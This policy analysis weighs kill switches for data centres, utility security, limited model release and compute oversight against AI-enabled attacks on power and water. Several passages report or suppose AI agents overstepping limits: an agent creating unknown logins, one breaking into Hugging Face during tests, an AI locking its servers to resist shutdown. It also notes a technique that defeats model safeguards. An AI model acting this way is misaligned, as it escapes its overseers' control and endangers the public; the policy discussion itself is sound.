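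Whether closing a data centre is worth the cost depends heavily on the size of the threat. Suppose a day's closure would cost customers $100 million, and an AI agent running there might black out a city of a million people for a day, costing about $144 million (at $6 per person-hour). The closure would be worth its cost only if it had at least about a 70 per cent chance of preventing the blackout. For a blackout costing $10 billion, a 1 per cent chance would be enough. This rough calculation leaves out deaths, which could result from either a blackout or a failure of hospital computers. It also assumes that officials know the probabilities, when in a real emergency they would probably be guessing.

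TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a broad shutdown would often do more damage than the incident. It recommends knowing which logins and network connections each agent can use, so that staff can block one agent without affecting anything else. Blocking one agent is usually better when it works, but in Colgan's example the agent had created logins that nobody knew about, so staff had no complete list of logins to block.

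The article also says that no emergency power would have prevented the break-ins of 2026. That is probably true, though a shutdown power is meant mainly to shorten incidents. AISI's staff stopped their own agents quickly, without needing a government order.

Someone could also misuse the switch. A hacker who could send a convincing false order might close several data centres without breaking into any of them, and a government might use the power against a company it disliked. Secure channels and regular exercises reduce the risk from false orders, while reports to the legislature and access to the courts reduce the risk of government abuse. A Washington Examiner opinion article goes much further in its title, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). It opens with an AI that attacks air traffic control and the power grid after changing the passwords on its own servers.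 In that situation, an order to the developer would be useless unless the developer had another way to stop the servers.

Supporters reply that these are reasons to design the power carefully. The American bill asks officials to consider a range of measures, from slowing a model down to shutting it off, so that a small incident doesn't lead to a national interruption. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies that can stop their agents will be able to sell them for more demanding work, much as good brakes let people drive faster. Ted Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful models, though the poll is weaker evidence that they agree on who should control that ability.

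Sobel has called the gap between the threats and Britain's preparedness "untenable". Miotti argues that a country isn't truly sovereign over AI if it can't stop a dangerous system on its own territory. This answers the suggestion that a shutdown power is pointless unless it works everywhere, though not the objection about models abroad.

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models may be the most persuasive argument for a law. If Lieu's office describes it correctly, the American government has already shut down AI models using a statute that Congress wrote to control exports. A dedicated law could set conditions for a shutdown, require a report to Congress and give the company a clear right of appeal. The action also suggests that the government can already stop a model when its developer is known and willing to obey. The larger gap is in situations like the one Colgan and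 colleagues describe, where the developer has no control and the data centre's operator doesn't know that anything is wrong.

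## Protecting utilities and restricting models instead

Compute rules and shutdown orders act on the hardware that runs AI. Governments and companies can also make utilities harder to disrupt and quicker to restore, or limit who can use a dangerous model and what it will do for them.

### Disconnecting, patching and running by hand

After the Zero Energy results of December 2026, Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take systems off the internet unless they need to be on it, record who owns the rest, and watch for intruders continuously. He also advised them to practise isolating and restoring damaged systems while keeping essential services running. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. Help Net Security reports that he considered risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. He also said that if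 owners can't patch or monitor an internet-facing system, they should assume that intruders may already be inside.

For water companies, disconnecting equipment is probably more useful than patching it. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that the hackers behind the American water attacks of July 2026 got into controllers without using a conventional software flaw, so a patch would not have stopped them. The article also describes a study by the security company Securin, which found that 42 per cent of the flaws in water equipment have no fix. On 17 November, 791 controllers of one type were still reachable online. About seven in ten such controllers connect through mobile networks, often with modems that contractors installed and sometimes didn't document, so a utility may not know that it has anything to disconnect.

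Manual operation limits the damage when an intruder gets in. In September 2024, ransomware blacked out the control screens at the water plant in Arkansas City, Kansas. Staff took the plant offline and ran it by hand, and customers never lost water, according to HPPR's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities* (2026). The city still paid $60,000 for investigators and lawyers and $105,000 for replacements, plus overtime. In Minot, North Dakota, staff read gauges by hand for 16 hours after a similar attack on a plant with about 80,000 users, according to OKDIARIO's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous*.

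But running a plant by hand takes more staff. Hammer, in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, points out that remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six. A utility that has cut its staff to match may not be able to operate for long without its computers. Electricity is also harder to manage by hand than water, because operators need readings from across the network as well as crews at the substations.

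AI could speed up patching, since models can now write usable patches as well as find flaws. Utilities may benefit last, because patches take months or years to reach control systems, according to POWER. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. If attackers routinely use AI to turn patches into exploits, as Epoch AI did with Firefox, the delay between a patch's release and its installation will become more dangerous, and utilities will depend even more on keeping equipment off the internet.

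Spare equipment matters most in the rarer attacks that destroy machinery. Large transformers take so long to replace that a spare in a warehouse could shorten an outage more than any software. But most of these transformers are nearly custom-made, so a spare may fit few other sites.

Recovery from a large attack would also require government agencies to work together. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber proposes a physical operations centre where civilian agencies, the armed forces and state officials could work together, since an attack might disrupt their communications. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is supposed to coordinate the response but has no clear authority to direct other agencies. Faulhaber also recommends free threat information for small companies and more joint exercises with infrastructure owners.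 CISA holds its main exercise every two years. At the rate AISI measured in February, the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete would grow about thirtyfold in that time.

### Why small utilities lag

Small utilities often lack money, urgency and technical expertise, and their old control systems need custom fixes, according to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*. Much of the money problem comes from their size. An incident like the one in Arkansas City, which cost $165,000 before overtime, would cost a town of 3,300 people $50 per resident, compared with 17 cents per resident for a utility serving a million people. Arkansas City has a one-person IT team, and many rural systems are smaller.

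Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, though. Hammer cites a 2024 EPA finding that more than 70 per cent of inspected water systems were violating basic federal security requirements. Some had never changed a default password or had left former employees' accounts active. Fixing either costs almost nothing, but somebody has to know about the problem and have time to deal with it.

CSIS wants Congress to require organisations to find and fix flaws, or at least reward them for doing so, and to fund the work for those that can't afford it. It also wants agencies and technology companies to share general-purpose patches and lend experts to utilities with unusual equipment. CISA would design a better system for tracking break-ins, and a new federally funded research centre would run it. Google, whose charitable arm paid for the report, sells both AI and security services, but small utilities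 would need most of this help whoever supplied it.

### Aid offered in 2026

| Scheme | What it offers | Who it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September | $1 billion in subsidised models, training and support, worldwide | No public number of utilities |
| Anthropic's programme for state and local governments | Up to $15 million in credits, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government | California and Texas among the first |
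| Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute, October | About $10 million in software, hardware and training | Up to 500 utilities |
| Project Watershed 250, August | Free services from 13 companies during a six-month federal pilot in Texas | No published target |
| Water Watch Center, August | Free help for water systems that serve fewer than 10,000 people | More than 100 systems in 26 states have made contact |

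OpenAI's $1 billion is by far the largest sum, but Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that it consists of access to models, training, technical support and partnerships. These don't replace old controllers, and Axios adds that many operators also need staff who understand the physical systems they are protecting. Anthropic's offer has the same limitation. SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments* describes it as help for governments in general, so water and power companies will get only part of it.

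These programmes reach few utilities compared with the need. More than 50,000 American utilities have yearly revenue below $100 million and may need support, according to Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026). Their scheme would give about $20,000 each to at most 1 per cent of them. A pilot in Texas could reach more, since the state has over 7,400 public water systems (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). But the announcement didn't specify how many would join, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*. The Water Watch Center has the clearest figure so far (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*), though a utility that has made contact may still have the same weak password.

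Members of Congress have proposed larger sums. A Senate bill would add $300 million a year for the security of water systems (Farmington Voice, *Lawmakers Push New Funding After Cyberattacks on Water Utilities*). Split evenly among the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems, that is $6,000 a year each, and a system would need more than 17 years of this funding to pay a replacement bill like Arkansas City's. Another bill would give the smallest and poorest rural communities $50 million a year for digital equipment, training and security (WaterTech Online, *FLOWS act provides grants for digital water monitoring upgrades*). A third would spend $100 million on a pilot that gives infrastructure operators free access to frontier models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*).

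### Limited release, refusals and account checks

Under Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public but gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as capable. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*. In June Anthropic added about 150 partners in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care organisations.

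Most utilities will benefit only indirectly, when a company that makes their equipment takes part. Hitachi, which supplies control systems, joined Glasswing in June (Hitachi, 2026). In October it became a founding partner of a second Anthropic programme, which builds Claude into products and services that infrastructure operators already buy. This arrangement suits a town with one IT employee better than credits do, because the supplier does most of the work.

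It is hard to restrict a model to approved users. Two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. The group was apparently only curious, and Anthropic found no evidence that its own systems were affected. If each of 200 partners independently had a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, there would be an 87 per cent chance of at least one leak. A developer can cut off such access once it notices, but it can't stop someone who has stolen the model's parameters from using them.

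After a model's public release, developers rely on its training to refuse harmful requests. They also monitor how customers use it and close suspicious accounts. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version of its newest model. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the public version has stricter safeguards and that customers who want broader help with hacking have to pass extra checks.

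These measures probably stop many casual attackers, but a determined group can get around them, as the spies Anthropic caught in 2025 did. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that defeats the safeguards of even the best-protected models. Account checks still help after safeguards fail, because the developer can find the attacker in its records and close the account.

None of this works for open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor or ban the people who download them. Such models may also be cheaper to use. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on one of its simulated networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

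### Testing and audits before release

An American executive order of 2 June 2026 called for the government to spend up to 30 days examining new frontier models before release. CSIS supports this and wants to make it compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Officials would test each model for 10 to 15 dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a complete cyberattack, and 10 to 15 kinds of misbehaviour, such as resisting shutdown. CSIS would also bar intelligence agencies from keeping any software flaws found this way for their own use, because a rival's model might find the same flaws within months.

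A review just before release comes too late to prevent accidents in a developer's own tests, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed going further, with laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have questioned its decision in June to continue its test despite an alarm. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

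The White House prefers voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, and in December the White House said that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover how companies isolate their tests, the audits could make break-ins like those of 2026 less likely, but because the commitments are voluntary, a company could ignore the auditors without breaking the law.

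### What is voluntary and what is binding

Most restrictions on models are voluntary. Glasswing, refusals and account checks are the developers' own policies, and AISI tests American models before release because the companies let it. The main exceptions are the EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks and California's disclosure law. Amodei's plan and CSIS's compulsory review are only proposals. Britain's AI minister promised in October to legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that the announcement gave regulators no new powers and placed no obligations on AI developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

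Utilities have more binding duties. Large American grid sites must meet security standards, and Hammer notes that federal rules require gas pipeline companies to rehearse falling back to manual operation. Water systems have basic federal requirements, but the EPA's inspections show that rules achieve little when utilities lack the staff to follow them. AWWA (2026), the American water utilities' association, asked Congress in August to provide money and consider a bill that would create an independent body, under EPA oversight, to write minimum requirements for the sector. The NCSC's advice and all the aid in the table are voluntary, so the utilities that most need help may never apply.

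### How the approaches compare

| | Protecting utilities | Restricting models | Overseeing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios it addresses best | Criminal attacks, runaway agents and faulty AI; state attacks in part | Runaway agents in developers' tests; criminals who use closed models | Runaway agents from large developers; a rival state's training of new models |
| How soon it works | Days for passwords and disconnection, months for patches, years for new equipment | As soon as the developer applies it | Already in part in the EU; years for chip tracking |
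| Who pays | Customers, taxpayers and donors | Developers, and taxpayers for official testing | Developers, cloud and chip companies, and taxpayers for regulators |
| Whether it works against open-weight models | Yes | Only before release, and only if the developer cooperates | Only before release, and poorly for foreign developers |

None of the three does much about data centres that disconnect from the grid too readily, which need ride-through rules.

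CSIS's plan shows how the approaches could complement each other. A compute threshold would identify models that deserve testing, the tests would show which are dangerous, and limited release would give defenders time to prepare. The benefits can also multiply, as in the invented utility example, where the expected loss with AI was $67.5 million a year. If better security halved each attempt's chance of success and restrictions on models halved the number of attempts, the loss would fall to about $17 million. Once an equally capable open-weight model appeared, attempts might return to their earlier level, but the better security would still keep the loss to about $34 million.

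The plan works only if utilities use the time it gives them. Many plants could not install a patch before open-weight models caught up, but they could change passwords and disconnect equipment.

### Whether the money would protect more people at utilities

The argument for spending on utilities first is strong for small outages. The July attackers needed no advanced model to reach water controllers, and better passwords and fewer internet connections protect a town whether or not an attacker uses AI. GovAI's view that a $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly precautions also supports this argument.

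Compute oversight uses little public money that could go to utilities instead. If each of the 36 people in the European Commission's evaluation unit costs $200,000 a year, the unit costs $7.2 million a year. Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute are offering $20,000 per utility, so at that rate the same money would help 360 utilities, or less than 1 per cent of the American ones that may need support. AI companies bear most of the other costs of compute rules, and a government that dropped the rules would not receive that money unless it taxed the companies.

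Protecting utilities and overseeing compute both require skilled people and legislators' time, which are hard to replace. An engineer who understands both AI and control systems can't spend the same week testing a model and fixing a waterworks, and Congress may pass only one law after a frightening summer of attacks. If the aim were only to prevent local water outages, minimum security requirements, with money to meet them, would be the better choice. But compute oversight also addresses other dangers, such as biological weapons, so it would be unfair to weigh its whole cost against only the outages it prevents.
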